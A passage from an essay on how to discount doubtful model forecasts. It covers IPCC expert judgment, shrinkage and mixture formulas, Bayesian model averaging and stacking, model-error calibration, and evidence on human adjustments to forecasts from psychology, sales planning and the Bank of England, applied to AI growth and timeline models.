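In *Expert Judgment for Climate Change Adaptation*, Thompson, Frigg and Helgeson (2016) praise the IPCC for admitting in 2013 that it relied on judgment, but criticize how it reached that judgment. In informal discussions while writing and revising the report, contributors agreed to downgrade their confidence in the simulations. This process does little to stop people from deferring to prominent colleagues, and outsiders can't follow it.

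Thompson and colleagues would replace it with structured interviews and publish the questions and the anonymous answers. Their example is a Dutch study of how much of certain toxic gases would kill a person. The researchers interviewed 27 toxicologists, tested them on questions with known answers and gave more weight to those who scored well.

They also argue that local forecasts need at least as large a discount as forecasts of global temperature, because the models are less reliable locally. In one comparison of regional simulations of North America, the pair of models that best reproduced the monsoon in the Southwest did worst on summer rain in the Northeast. A British government service nevertheless offered probabilities for areas 25 kilometers across, taken more or less directly from simulations.

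The criticism of the IPCC's method is partly right. Readers can check that the models' range matched the separate estimate of the transient response, but they cannot verify that the remaining doubts justified a drop from "very likely" to "likely" and no further. A formula would also have required judgment. The IPCC's 2007 formula gave a range from 40% below the models' average to 60% above it, and somebody had to choose those percentages. Collins and colleagues considered this rule unsuitable for scenarios in which warming levels off.

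The best defense of the downgrade is that the panel announced it, explained it and published it beside the original range after a long review, so anyone who disagreed could remove it. Later panel scientists could also criticize it, as Lee and colleagues did when they listed several drawbacks of the 2013 approach. The 2021 method is easier to reproduce because its steps are explicit. A scientist who accepts Gyuleva's higher transient response can put it into the same equations.

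### The next ensemble

Modeling centers began the first runs for CMIP7, the ensemble for the IPCC's next assessment, in spring 2026. More than 30 centers are expected to take part, according to Carbon Brief's *How CMIP7 will shape the next wave of climate science*. In *The CMIP7 emissions scenarios*, Hausfather (2026) wrote in September that the first results were due later that year. In the meantime, he projected warming with a simple model, run with 841 combinations of settings that were all consistent with past warming and the IPCC's 2021 estimate of climate sensitivity. If current policies continue, the model projects warming of 2.9 °C above preindustrial levels in 2100, with a 90% range of 2.2 to 3.9 °C. These figures would also be too low if Gyuleva is right.

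Two changes are relevant to how the IPCC will discount the new models. Earlier rounds gave every model the same future concentrations of carbon dioxide. In CMIP7, models that can calculate concentrations from emissions will do so, and the spread of the ensemble's results will therefore include uncertainty about how much carbon the land and oceans absorb. CMIP7 scientists have also built a Rapid Evaluation Framework, software that tests the models against observations and publishes the results alongside the models' output, according to a presentation on the European Space Agency's website.

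The tests won't determine how much weight each model should get. Statisticians have formal methods for weighting models, but Lee and colleagues found none robust enough for general use, and the IPCC will still need judgment to turn test scores into a projection in its next report.

### What AI modelers lack

Climate scientists could discount their models in this way because dozens of teams had built them, and because they could test them against temperature records, satellite data and evidence from ancient climates. They also had a common vocabulary for stating the result.

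There are few AI modeling teams, and they borrow each other's inputs, as GATE did with Cotra's compute estimate. Ten more models that used the same estimate would add little evidence about whether it is right.

The shortage of past data is harder to fix. AI modelers can test their assumptions about chips, algorithms and benchmark scores, and Roodman tested his growth model on centuries of economic history, but they have no record of an economy in which AI does half the work. Climate scientists can study periods millions of years ago that were warmer than today. Even with that evidence, the IPCC may have chosen a misleading period for grading its models.

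Epoch AI warns that GATE's numbers are unreliable but doesn't say how much probability readers should leave for outcomes outside the model's range. The IPCC gave a number for its own climate models in 2013, even though it had no formula for calculating one.

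## Turning a doubted output into a probability

The IPCC chose the size of its 2013 discount by discussion, without a formula. Formulas exist for combining a model's result with doubts about it, but each needs at least one number that doesn't come from the model. Suppose someone who had never heard of GATE would expect the world economy to grow by about 3% in a given year. The formulas differ on how far GATE's result of 23% growth should move her estimate.

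### The result as a noisy measurement

She could treat the model like a cheap thermometer, which carries some information but can be a long way off. Her *prior* is what she believes before reading it. If the prior and the thermometer's error both follow the bell-shaped normal distribution, Bayes' rule gives

combined estimate = (m₀/s² + m₁/e²) / (1/s² + 1/e²)

Here m₀ is the center of her prior and s its standard deviation, while m₁ is the model's result and e the standard deviation of its error. The weights on m₀ and m₁ are proportional to 1/s² and 1/e², so the more uncertain number counts less. Statisticians call this *shrinkage* because it pulls a surprising result back toward the prior.

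As an illustration, let the prior be 3% with a standard deviation of 2 points, and let the model's 23% have an error of 20 points. The weights are 1/4 and 1/400, so the prior counts a hundred times as much as the model:

(0.75 + 0.0575) / 0.2525 ≈ 3.2%

Holden Karnofsky, then running the charity evaluator GiveWell, argued for this kind of adjustment in *Why we can’t take expected value estimates literally (even when they’re unbiased)* (2011). Some donors were ranking charities by rough calculations of the good done per dollar. Karnofsky compared this with preferring a restaurant that has three reviews averaging 5 stars to one that has 200 averaging 4.75. The website BeerAdvocate avoided that mistake by adding ten imaginary reviews, at the site's average of 3.66, to every beer. The same rule would give the first restaurant 3.97 and the second 4.70. For charities, which have no count of reviews,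 Dario Amodei, who later co-founded Anthropic, worked out the formula above.

Under this formula, a bolder claim with no better evidence behind it should persuade less, which many people find odd at first. Suppose the error of each growth forecast is as large as its distance from 3%. With the same prior as before, a forecast of 5% moves the combined estimate to 4%, a forecast of 23% moves it to 3.2%, and a forecast of 103% moves it to 3.04%. Karnofsky used this result against "Pascal's mugging", in which a stranger demands a few dollars and threatens to harm an unimaginably large number of people if he doesn't get them.

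The weakness of the method is that someone has to choose both standard deviations. The table shows the combined estimate for other illustrative choices.

| Standard deviation of the prior | Model error 5 points | Model error 10 points | Model error 20 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 5.8% | 3.8% | 3.2% |
| 5 points | 13% | 7% | 4.2% |
| 10 points | 19% | 13% | 7% |

A Monte Carlo simulation can't estimate the model's error, because it leaves out structural uncertainty. Historical data can't determine the width of the prior either. A standard deviation of 2 points may describe recent decades well, but using it for a year in which AI does a large share of the work assumes that year will resemble those decades.

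*Bayesian Adjustment Does Not Defeat Existential Risk Charity* makes this objection to Karnofsky's own examples, in which the estimate lies ten standard deviations above the prior mean. Under a normal prior, a value that far out is about 10²² times less likely than the mean, so the prior nearly rules out the surprising result before anyone does the analysis. The growth illustration has the same flaw, since 23% is also ten standard deviations above 3%. Someone in 1700 with a prior that narrow, based on the growth of earlier centuries, would have ruled out the industrial revolution.

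Karnofsky didn't want people to plug numbers into the formula. He thought people can rarely write down a good prior, and that a formula that leaves out most of what they know can do worse than an openly stated intuition. Amodei agreed in the comments that such precise calculations are too error-prone, and said he had meant the mathematics to show why raw estimates mislead.

### A chance that the model is right

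Another way to discount a model is to give it some probability p of being right, and to use the prior otherwise. The result is a *mixture* of two distributions:

overall distribution = p × (model's distribution) + (1 − p) × (prior)

If p is 5%, again as an illustration, mean growth is 0.05 × 23 + 0.95 × 3 = 4%. This is close to the 3.2% from shrinkage, but the two methods give very different chances of extreme growth.

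| | Shrinkage | Mixture, p = 5% | Mixture, p = 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean growth | 3.2% | 4.0% | 3.2% |
| Chance of growth above 20% | Less than one in a quadrillion | 5% | 1% |

The means are close because both methods average 3% and 23% with very little weight on 23%. Shrinkage gives 23% a weight of about 1%, so a mixture with p at 1% has the same mean. But shrinkage combines the two numbers into a single normal distribution centered around 3.2%, with almost no probability in its far tail. A mixture keeps the two possibilities separate, and growth is 23% in one of them.

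Shrinkage suits errors that build up from many small sources. In a comment on Karnofsky's post, the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord gave the example of an IQ test. Someone who scores 150 on one test will probably score lower on the next, because the first score probably included some luck. A mixture suits a result that depends mainly on a yes-or-no question, such as whether AI can eventually do every task. GATE's optional uncertainty add-on is a mixture in which automation either stops at 30% of tasks or reaches all of them.

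The mixture seems closer to the real situation for a year in which AI might transform the economy. For 2027, p should be far below 5%, because the 23% depends on investment that did not happen in 2025. If p is one in a thousand, as Fradkin and Benzell suggested, the mean is 3.02%.

Most models are neither exactly right nor useless, so two branches are usually too few. If GATE overstates growth, the true rate could be 8% rather than 3%. An illustrative mixture with a 5% chance of 23% growth, a 15% chance of 8% and an 80% chance of 3% has a mean of 4.75%, compared with 4% for the two-branch mixture. The 0.75-point increase comes entirely from adding the 8% branch, which no model produced.

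It is also easy to set p too high by considering how reliable the model is but not how plausible its result was beforehand. *Bayesian Adjustment Does Not Defeat Existential Risk Charity* gives an example in which a project's return can be 0, 1 or 100, and the chance of 100 before any analysis is one in 10,000. A model's analysis gives the correct answer half the time and otherwise picks one of the three values at random. It therefore reports 100 two thirds of the time if the true return is 100, and one sixth of the time if it is not. A report of 100 makes that return about four times as likely, which raises its chance from 0.01% to about 0.04%, so a p of 50% would be far too high.

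Karnofsky objected to mixtures on similar grounds. People who assume that an analysis is "99.99% likely to be wrong" feel cautious, but if the claimed benefit is large enough, the remaining 0.01% still dominates the average. Roodman's growth model is an extreme case. It reaches infinite output in 2047, so giving the model any probability p above zero makes expected output infinite. The mixture can still produce a sensible median, or a sensible probability of growth above 30%, but its mean is meaningless.

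A mean also hides whether the reasoning behind it is solid or shaky. For this reason, GiveWell's *Modeling Extreme Model Uncertainty* objects to folding every doubt into a single adjusted probability and then acting on it.

### Averaging several models

With more than one model, data can set the weights. In *Bayesian model averaging*, each model Mₖ starts with a prior probability and gains or loses weight according to how probable it made the data:

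P(growth | data) = Σₖ P(growth | Mₖ, data) × P(Mₖ | data)

P(Mₖ | data) ∝ P(data | Mₖ) × P(Mₖ)

Suppose a steady-growth model predicts 3% and an accelerating one predicts 23%, and the two have equal prior probabilities. If the growth of recent decades is 19 times as probable under the steady model as under the accelerating one, their weights become 95% and 5%. The mean prediction is again 4%, but this time the 5% weight comes from evidence.

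These weights are probabilities that a model is true, so they make sense only if one of the candidates is true. Yao, Vehtari and colleagues (2017) explain in *Using stacking to average Bayesian predictive distributions* that when none is true, the method puts all its weight on the candidate closest to the truth as data accumulate, even if that candidate is badly wrong. Suppose that two false models compete and each year of data favors one of them by a factor of 1.2. After 50 years that model is ahead by about 9,000 to 1, which looks like near certainty that it is true, although it is only the better of two wrong models.

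Yao and colleagues also point out that the weights depend on choices that hardly affect a model's predictions. Suppose a model's parameter turns out to be between −1 and 1. The data determine it almost completely whether the modeler's prior covered a range of about 10 or about 1,000, but the wider prior cuts the model's weight by a factor of about 100.

Economists routinely average models they know are false. *Model Averaging and its Use in Economics* (2017) describes the main objection as a logical tension between knowing that none of the models is true and assigning each a probability of being true. It defends averaging on the practical ground that a weighted mixture can come closer to the truth than any single model in it.

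Yao and colleagues prefer *stacking*, which drops the question of which model is true. It leaves out one data point at a time, asks how well each model predicts that point from the rest, and chooses the weights wₖ that maximize

Σᵢ log( Σₖ wₖ × P(yᵢ | other data, Mₖ) )

where yᵢ is the point left out. A model can earn weight by predicting well where the others fail, even if it is worse overall.

A small experiment shows that a weight near 100% can be misleading. In *Stacking-Based Weighting for Large Language Bayes in M-Open Settings* (Bhide, Gupta and colleagues, 2026), a language model wrote 250 candidate statistical programs for each of three tasks: predicting US counties' yearly losses from wildfires, inland floods and hurricanes. In every task, Bayesian model averaging put at least 99.8% of the weight on one program. Stacking divided the weight between two or three, and for hurricanes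 it gave almost none to the program that averaging had favored. The two methods scored about the same on ten held-out counties per task. That is a weak test, but it showed no predictive advantage to justify the near certainty.

Neither method helps when the models agree about the past and disagree about the future. Past data can't distinguish Weitzman's damage function from the one in DICE, so a person ends with the same weights she started with. The same is true of two growth models whose predictions differ only after AI does half of all work. In these cases the 5% is still a guess, even if elaborate software produced it.

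### Adding the model's own error to the equation

Engineers who simulate physical systems often have one model, plenty of measurements, and good reason to think the model is slightly wrong. Kennedy and O’Hagan, in *Bayesian Calibration of Computer Models*, published in 2001, proposed putting the error into the equation. The approach is perhaps the most widely cited explicit treatment of model error, according to *Implicit and explicit treatments of model error in numerical simulation* (2025). In simplified form,

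measurement = η(x, θ) + δ(x) + ε

where η is the model, x the conditions, θ the model's settings and ε the measurement noise. The *discrepancy* δ(x) is the gap that remains between the model and reality even with the best settings. Kennedy and O'Hagan treat it as an unknown smooth curve and estimate it together with θ. They tried the method on data from a release of radiation at Tomsk in Russia.

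*Inverting an Imperfect Model* (O'Hagan, 2015) shows what goes wrong without the discrepancy term. Its example is a machine that would turn effort x into work at a constant rate of 0.65 if there were no friction. Friction wastes more as the effort rises, so the real output is 0.65x / (1 + 0.05x). An analyst who ignores friction fits a straight line through measurements at efforts between 0.1 and 4. With 11 measurements, she estimates a rate of 0.562, with a standard deviation of 0.029. With 91, she estimates 0.571, and the standard deviation falls to 0.012. With unlimited data, she would be certain that the rate is 0.565, when it is actually 0.65.

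Her line is only slightly off inside the range of her data. At an effort of 4, it gives 2.26 units of work, while the real figure is 2.17. At an effort of 20, which is outside that range, it gives 11.3, while the real figure is 6.5.

With the discrepancy term, more data improve predictions inside the measured range but not far outside it, where the data contain no information about δ. The estimate of the machine's rate becomes less certain, which is an improvement, but in O'Hagan's example it still misses 0.65. Any rate the analyst proposes fits the data perfectly with some discrepancy curve, so the measurements can't separate the rate from the discrepancy. *A Review of Bayesian Surrogate Modeling for High-Dimensional Computer Simulations* (2026) notes that the analyst's initial assumptions about δ can affect her estimates of the settings however much data she collects.

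O'Hagan's remedy is better prior knowledge of δ, the difference between reality and the model's output. For example, an engineer who knows about friction can require δ to be zero at zero effort and increasingly negative as effort increases. But extrapolating requires good knowledge of δ in conditions nobody has observed, which he calls "seriously challenging".

Anyone who forecasts an economy transformed by AI is in that position and has to choose δ by judgment. If she centers it on zero with a standard deviation of 20 points, she is back at the noisy thermometer, and the 20 is as much a guess as before. Including δ still helps somewhat, because it puts the guess in the equation, where others can see and change it.

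### When the argument itself may be wrong

Ord's objection to taking calculations at face value concerns very small probabilities. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, imagine a report that puts the chance of some catastrophe at one in a billion. The report's authors may have made a mistake, so the figure is really the chance of catastrophe if their argument is sound. Writing X for the catastrophe and A for "the argument is sound",

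P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

In their illustration, the argument has a one in a thousand chance of being unsound, and if it is unsound, the catastrophe has a one in a thousand chance of happening. The second term, the risk from an unsound argument, is then 0.001 × 0.001, or one in a million. The reported risk of one in a billion adds only a tenth of a percent to that, so the overall risk is about a thousand times the reported one.

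The same correction hardly matters for larger risks. If the reported risk had been 10%, the formula would give 9.99%. Only a much greater chance that the argument is flawed would noticeably change an estimate that large.

A one in a thousand chance of a serious flaw is, if anything, too low an estimate. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between one in a thousand and one in a hundred papers if all of them faced the same scrutiny as the leading ones, and many flawed papers are never retracted. About 11% of the statistical results in a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* contained errors. Even hospital staff, who have strong reasons to be careful, get 1–2% of drug doses wrong.

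Ord and colleagues suggest asking separately whether the underlying theory, the model and the calculations are adequate. Physicists understood the theory behind the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test, but their model left out a reaction involving lithium-7. The bomb yielded 15 megatons instead of the predicted 4 to 8. Lord Kelvin's estimate that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old was wrong because the theory was inadequate, as nobody yet knew about radioactivity.

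The paper applies the formula to particle accelerators, which some people feared could destroy the planet. A safety analysis for one collider put the risk below 2 in a billion per year, using an argument with about 30 steps. If each step had a one in ten thousand chance of error, the whole argument would have a 0.3% chance of being wrong. The argument did have a gap. It relied partly on the Earth and other bodies having survived natural collisions, but people can only find themselves on a planet that has survived. Two researchers noticed this after the collider had been running for five years. Their repaired argument gave an even lower limit of one in a trillion per year.

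According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), a physicist who worked on the safety of the Large Hadron Collider once spoke of a probability below 10⁻⁴⁰. No single argument can support such a figure. *Confidence levels inside and outside an argument* points out that an argument someone trusts 99% can lower a probability by a factor of about a hundred at most. Several independent arguments can lower it further. For example, if three each have a 1% chance of being flawed, the chance that all three are flawed is one in a million. The collider's main safety paper had this structure. It argued that any black holes would evaporate, that stable ones would probably not lose their charge, and that dangerous ones would already have destroyed stars that astronomers can still see.

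In Roodman's growth model, the chance that the economy never explodes is 1 in 10⁶⁹. If, for illustration, there is a 10% chance that his equation has the wrong form, and a 50% chance of an explosion in that case, then the chance of no explosion is 5%.

Election forecasts offer a milder example. Before the 2016 US election, the Princeton Election Consortium's *All estimates point toward HRC>50% probability. What determines the exact number?* gave Hillary Clinton a 98–99% chance of winning, or about 95% under a more conservative assumption, while FiveThirtyEight gave her 60–70%. She lost. One loss can't prove a forecast wrong, but a reader who was only 80% confident in the model behind the 99% forecast, and would otherwise have called the race even, should have put her chance of winning at about 89%. That makes her chance of losing about 11%, eleven times the model's 1%.

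P(X | not A) is the hard term to estimate, and the final probability depends heavily on it, as these illustrative figures for a reported risk of one in a billion show.

| Chance the argument is unsound | Chance of catastrophe if it is | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | About 1 in a million |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in a million | About 2 in a billion |
| 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 | About 1 in 100,000 |
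| 1 in 100 | 1 in a billion | About 1 in a billion |

In his exchange with Ord, Karnofsky named *Probing the Improbable* as an example of the reasoning he opposed. The paper states that even if its own argument had a 90% chance of being flawed, the one-in-a-billion probability would still rise to about one in ten million. Karnofsky saw this as another case of the "99.99% likely to be wrong" move, an aggressive claim that looks conservative. Ord answered that the paper follows Bayes' rule but uses a prior that is neither normal nor log-normal, because neither fits this kind of case.

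Ord is right about the form of the calculation, because a catastrophe either happens or doesn't, so there is no measured quantity to shrink. Karnofsky's worry still applies to the choice of P(X | not A), since one in a thousand sounds modest but may be far too high. A flaw in the proof that something is safe doesn't make it dangerous. Ord and colleagues accept this for trivial acts such as dropping a pencil, where no known mechanism leads to disaster and not dropping it seems just as likely to cause one. For an accelerator or a new AI system, people have described possible mechanisms, and the figure should be based on how plausible those are.

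### Counting the same evidence twice

All these formulas assume that the prior and the model's result rest on separate evidence, which is often false. Suppose a modeler gets a raw result of 23% with an error of 10 points, combines it with a prior that has a mean of 3% and a standard deviation of 5 points, and publishes 7%. A reader with the same prior should accept the 7%. If he mistakes it for a raw result and shrinks it again, he gets about 5.2% and has counted the prior twice. *Bayesian Adjustment Does Not Defeat Existential Risk Charity* quotes a commenter's rule that people should adjust someone's estimate only as far as their own prior differs from that person's.

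Readers can follow this rule only if they know what the published number already includes. *In defence of epistemic modesty* recommends keeping two probabilities separate, for instance 0.8 from one's own reading of the evidence and 0.6 after allowing for the views of equally informed people. It argues that the 0.8 is usually more useful to publish, because others can combine it with their own views without counting anyone's views twice. Modelers who publish an untuned output beside their overall forecast, as Lifland does, also help readers avoid this double counting.

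Models can also share inputs. If ten independent models all gave 23% with an error of 20 points each, their average would have an error of about 6 points, and shrinking it toward the original illustrative prior would give 4.8%. If all ten used the same doubtful input and had no other source of error, the answer would stay at 3.2%. AI models that use Cotra's compute estimate are closer to the second case.

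### Which way unknown errors push

A modeler who suspects that her program contains bugs she hasn't found should widen the range around its result. An unknown bug could have lowered the figure as easily as raised it, so she should move the center of the range only if she has a reason to expect errors in one direction.

A modeler sometimes has a reason to adjust her model's output, such as knowing that the model leaves out a source of delay. A track record can also be a reason. Karnofsky reported that the more GiveWell dug into estimates of a charity's cost-effectiveness, the more unwarranted optimism it found.

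Selection is a less obvious reason a result may be too high. If ten unbiased models had typical errors of 10 points around a true growth rate of 5%, the highest of the ten would show about 20% on average. Someone who hears only about the most striking model should expect its estimate to be too high.

Symmetrical doubt can still move a combined estimate, because a wider error makes the reader rely less on the model and more on the prior. In the illustrative table of combined estimates, the prior has a standard deviation of 5 points, and doubling the model's error from 10 to 20 points lowers the combined estimate from 7% to 4.2%. The range around the model's own result is still centered on 23%.

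Doubt about a model should also move a probability close to 0 or 1 back toward what the reader would have believed without the model. *Confidence levels inside and outside an argument* gives the example of an election model that puts the incumbent's chance of losing at one in a billion. Without the model, the reader would have put that chance at about 50%, and any flaw weakens the strong evidence that moved it away from there. This answers a defender who says that a flawed model is as likely to be too low as too high. The same reasoning doesn't change the probability that a given lottery ticket wins. In a draw of a billion tickets, one in a billion is already the prior for each ticket, and a rigged draw is no more likely to favor one ticket than another.

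The scale on which doubt is symmetrical also matters. If a forecaster expects an event in four years and thinks she is equally likely to be off by a factor of two either way, the event arrives in two years or in eight. Her median can stay at four, but the average is five. When the natural logarithm of a quantity is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, its mean is about 1.65 times its median. Doubt that is symmetrical in factors therefore makes the average date later, even without evidence of a delay.

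Lifland expects the Automated Coder later than his model predicts, partly because the model may contain unknown mistakes. That justifies a later date only if he has evidence that mistakes in such models usually make the date too early, or a prior that favors later dates. The bugs that critics found in his 2025 model are some evidence that mistakes make the date too early, since correcting them moved its forecast more than two years later.

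## When judgment improves on a model and when it does not

Other fields have data on whether adjustments like Lifland's tend to improve forecasts. The best records come from psychology, company sales and central banking, where forecasters usually learn the outcome within months or a few years and somebody has kept both the formula's prediction and the human one.

### Formulas against experts

In his 1954 book *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, Paul Meehl, a psychologist who also treated patients, compared clinicians' predictions of what people would do with those of formulas fitted to earlier cases whose outcomes were known. A clinician would study a person's file, perhaps interview them, and form an opinion. Meehl reviewed about twenty studies on questions such as which students would do well in college and which prisoners would break parole. The formulas did as well as the clinicians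 or better in nearly all of them.

Four decades later, Meehl was still making the argument, now with 136 studies. In *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, he and Grove called the formula "almost invariably equal to or superior to" the expert.

Formulas typically have only a modest advantage over experts, though. In *Clinical versus mechanical prediction*, a statistical summary of this research published in 2000, Grove, Zald and colleagues found that formulas were about 10% more accurate on average. Formulas did substantially better in 33–47% of the studies, depending on the analysis, and experts did substantially better in 6–16%. In about half the studies, the two performed about equally well. Formulas kept their advantage even over experienced experts, and experts did relatively worse when the evidence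 included an interview.

One reason formulas beat unaided judgment is that they give the same answer to the same facts every time. Carlsmith's estimate of AI risk shifted with his mood even when the evidence hadn't changed.

But the formulas in these studies had a big advantage over models of AI, because they were fitted to known outcomes, such as whether hundreds of paroled prisoners reoffended. GATE's builders had no past cases to fit and chose many of its settings by judgment. Comparing GATE with an economist's opinion is therefore closer to comparing two opinions, one of them written as equations. Writing an opinion as equations helps with consistency, but Meehl's evidence gives no reason to presume that the equations are more accurate.

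### The broken leg

Meehl allowed an exception to relying on formulas. Suppose a formula gives a professor a 90% chance of going to the movies tonight, but we then learn that he has just broken his leg. The formula has no term for broken legs because hardly any of the earlier cases involved one, so a sensible person would overrule it.

The broken-leg exception is sound, but people apply it too often. Suppose the formula predicts on 1,000 evenings that the professor will go to a movie, and is right on 900 of them. Suppose also that a broken leg explains 10 of the 100 misses. An expert who overrules the formula on only those 10 evenings gets 910 right. If she also overrules it on 100 other evenings because the professor looks tired, and looking tired makes no difference, she is wrong on about 91 of them and her total drops to about 830. Overruling a yes-or-no prediction helps only when the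 new fact makes the opposite outcome more likely than not.

The AI investment that GATE's default run called for in 2025 never happened. That is a clear "broken leg", a specific fact that justifies overriding a model. A general feeling that a model must be missing something is closer to the "tired look", a vague impression that gives weaker grounds for overriding it.

### Sixty thousand sales forecasts

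Most adjustments change a number, so their size matters as well as their direction. Companies that sell many products have the best data on this. *Producing more efficient demand forecasts* (Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues, 2006) describes the usual routine. Software forecasts each product's sales with a simple statistical method that uses only that product's past sales. A planner then adjusts the forecast for exceptional events that the software can't account for, such as a half-price promotion that starts on Monday.

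The team collected more than 60,000 of these forecasts from four companies and compared both versions with actual sales. Planners often adjusted the forecasts. In one organization they changed 91% of them, according to Petropoulos (2015).

Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues (2009) found that the adjustments raised accuracy on average in three of the four companies. Large adjustments brought bigger average gains, and small ones often reduced accuracy. Upward adjustments were much less likely to help than downward ones and more often went in the wrong direction, which the team attributed to a general bias toward optimism. Large adjustments probably help more because a planner who changes a forecast a great deal usually knows about something like the promotion, while one who changes it by a few percent may just be tidying it up.

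In *Good and Bad Judgment in Forecasting*, an article for business forecasters, Fildes and Goodwin (2007) concluded that planners adjust forecasts too often. They asked readers whether halving their adjustments would make their forecasts less accurate.

A little algebra shows how good an adjustment has to be. If the model's forecast is too low by d, and the planner raises it by a, the change in the squared error is

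(d − a)² − d² = a(a − 2d)

Adjusting a forecast improves it when the adjustment is in the right direction and less than twice as large as needed. A planner who raises a forecast from 100 to 140 improves it if sales turn out to be 125 and makes it worse if they turn out to be 115, because the dividing line is the halfway point, 120. The same rule applies on average over many adjustments, so planners can overshoot by nearly a factor of two and still improve accuracy.

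A company that keeps records can forecast better than either the software or the planners. Suppose that when planners add 40, the software's forecast was too low by an average of 12. Adding 40 makes the forecasts worse, but adding 12 would make them better, so the planners are right to raise the forecast but raise it too much. Fildes and his colleagues built statistical corrections for such biases from their own data.

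### How the Bank of England adjusts its model

Central banks adjust models of whole economies. After inflation rose far above its forecasts, the Bank of England asked Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the US Federal Reserve, to review its forecasting.

Bernanke (2024), in *Forecasting for monetary policy making and communication at the Bank of England*, describes forecasts that rely heavily on judgment. The Bank's main model, COMPASS, is a set of equations for how households and firms behave. Staff combine it with more specialized models and change the results where they think the models are wrong. The nine members of the Monetary Policy Committee, who set interest rates, then add their own judgments. For example, they came to believe that high inflation was pushing up wages by more, and for longer, than the models predicted, so they changed the forecasts of inflation and wages.

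The Bank of England's *Forecast Evaluation Report* (January 2026) compared the Bank's published forecasts for 2015–25 with those COMPASS would have produced alone. The table shows COMPASS's typical error divided by the Bank's, so a figure above 1 means the Bank did better.

| | Current quarter | One year ahead | Two years ahead | Three years ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inflation | 3.1 | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
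| GDP growth | 2.8 | 1.3 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Wage growth | 1.1 | 1.9 | 1.1 | 1.0 |

Staff forecast inflation and GDP far more accurately than the model for the current quarter, when they have surveys and fresh data. The Bank attributes much of the GDP result to staff judgment, though the pandemic also accounts for a large part of it. Two or three years ahead, the staff's extra work added almost no accuracy, and the raw model was slightly better on inflation.

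The table does not isolate the effect of judgment at either short or long range. The current-quarter forecasts also draw on separate statistical models, so not all of their advantage comes from judgment. At longer range, the comparison probably favors COMPASS. The Bank scored a version it adopted only in February 2025, which handles energy better, and energy prices had caused many of the worst errors of the decade. COMPASS also started its longer forecasts from the staff's own near-term estimates.

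For unemployment the Bank published no COMPASS comparison, but it did test a very simple formula that predicts the rate from its own past values. The formula's typical error was about a third of the Bank's for the current quarter and a fifth smaller than the Bank's a year ahead, though the Bank did better beyond that. The Bank's errors came partly from a convention that forecasts must assume announced government policy. In February 2021 people widely expected the government to extend its furlough scheme, which was keeping workers off the unemployment count. The convention kept that expectation out of the Bank's forecast, which assumed that the scheme would end on schedule. The government extended it shortly afterward.

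*Forecasting for monetary policy* (2025) found the Bank's inflation forecasts accurate relative to common benchmarks, despite the large errors of recent years. The typical error a year ahead was 0.6 percentage points in 2015–19 and 3.7 points in 2022–25. Bernanke calculated a correlation of 0.97 between the Bank's errors on inflation a year ahead and those of outside forecasters, so agreement among them was no sign that they were right.

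### Judgment that hides a weak model

Bernanke's main worry about judgment was that it accumulates, because each quarter's forecast starts from the previous one and adds new judgments to the old ones. COMPASS assumed that people always expect inflation to settle at 2% in the long run, and it tended to predict that the economy would return to normal too quickly. Staff gradually relied on it less and made more changes by hand. Bernanke warned that such changes can "paper over problems with the models" and make people slower to notice that the economy has changed.

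He wanted the Bank to keep using judgment, and he pointed out that no central bank relies on models alone. He wanted staff to check regularly which forecasts depend mostly on judgment and to question why. He also wanted software that could split a past error into the parts due to judgment, the models, and outside assumptions such as energy prices. The 2026 evaluation did some of this. When staff reran the August 2021 inflation forecast with the energy prices that actually followed, its peak error of 8.2 points fell by about half.

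Some adjustments are also meant to send a signal about policy, not just to make the forecast more accurate. The Bank's forecast assumes that interest rates will follow the path that financial markets expect. If that path would push inflation well below 2%, publishing the result hints that the markets are wrong about rates. In the speech *Central reservations*, Taylor (2026), a member of the committee, says that it sometimes added a sizable judgment to the forecast to send the right signal about policy. By his account, inflation returned to 2% in recent forecasts only because they implied a rebound in demand, which never came, and the economy was repeatedly weaker than forecast from February 2025 to February 2026. Taylor also thinks that the interest rates built into those forecasts were too high, so the diagnosis suits his views on policy. Still, an outsider who scored these adjustments only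 on accuracy would partly miss their purpose.

The Bank of England (2024) accepted all twelve of Bernanke's recommendations and admitted that it had struggled to balance models and judgment during the recent shocks. It has since updated COMPASS and published its evaluation along with the code and data. It has also lowered the status of the forecast, which used to represent the committee's "best collective judgement" and is now a projection that a majority of members consider a reasonable baseline. In April 2026 it published three scenarios and no central forecast. It had last omitted a central forecast in May 2020, when it published a single scenario.

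Evaluating forecasts doesn't ensure that anyone will correct them. An internal evaluation in 2015 found that the Bank tended to predict too much unemployment. The 2026 report found the same bias over the next decade, averaging 0.4 percentage points in forecasts made a year ahead. Subtracting 0.4 from every forecast would have been easy and would have helped for most of that period. But since the end of 2024, unemployment has been higher than the Bank expected, so the subtraction would now make the forecasts worse.

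### Abandoning a formula after it errs

People also misjudge when to stop using a formula. Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey published experiments in 2015 on what they named *algorithm aversion*. Participants predicted outcomes such as how well business school students had done, and could stake a bonus on a formula's predictions or on a person's. Those who had seen the formula make predictions, including mistakes, were less willing to rely on it than those who hadn't, even when they had also seen it beat the person. They lost confidence in the formula more quickly than in a human who made the same mistake.

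The same researchers later found that people are much more willing to use an imperfect formula if they can change its answers, even slightly. Participants who could make only small changes were about as satisfied as those who could make large ones, and they forecast better than people who had to choose between the formula's forecasts and their own. A small, capped adjustment may therefore be worth allowing even if it adds no accuracy, because it keeps people from rejecting the formula.

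The experiments are a warning to anyone who gave up on AI timeline models when titotal found a bug in one. A reader who relies on intuition instead is using a method whose errors nobody can list. But abandoning a formula is a mistake only if it forecasts better than the person's own judgment. The participants had seen evidence that their formula did, whereas no AI timeline or growth model has a comparable forecasting record.

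### Whether AI forecasters meet the conditions

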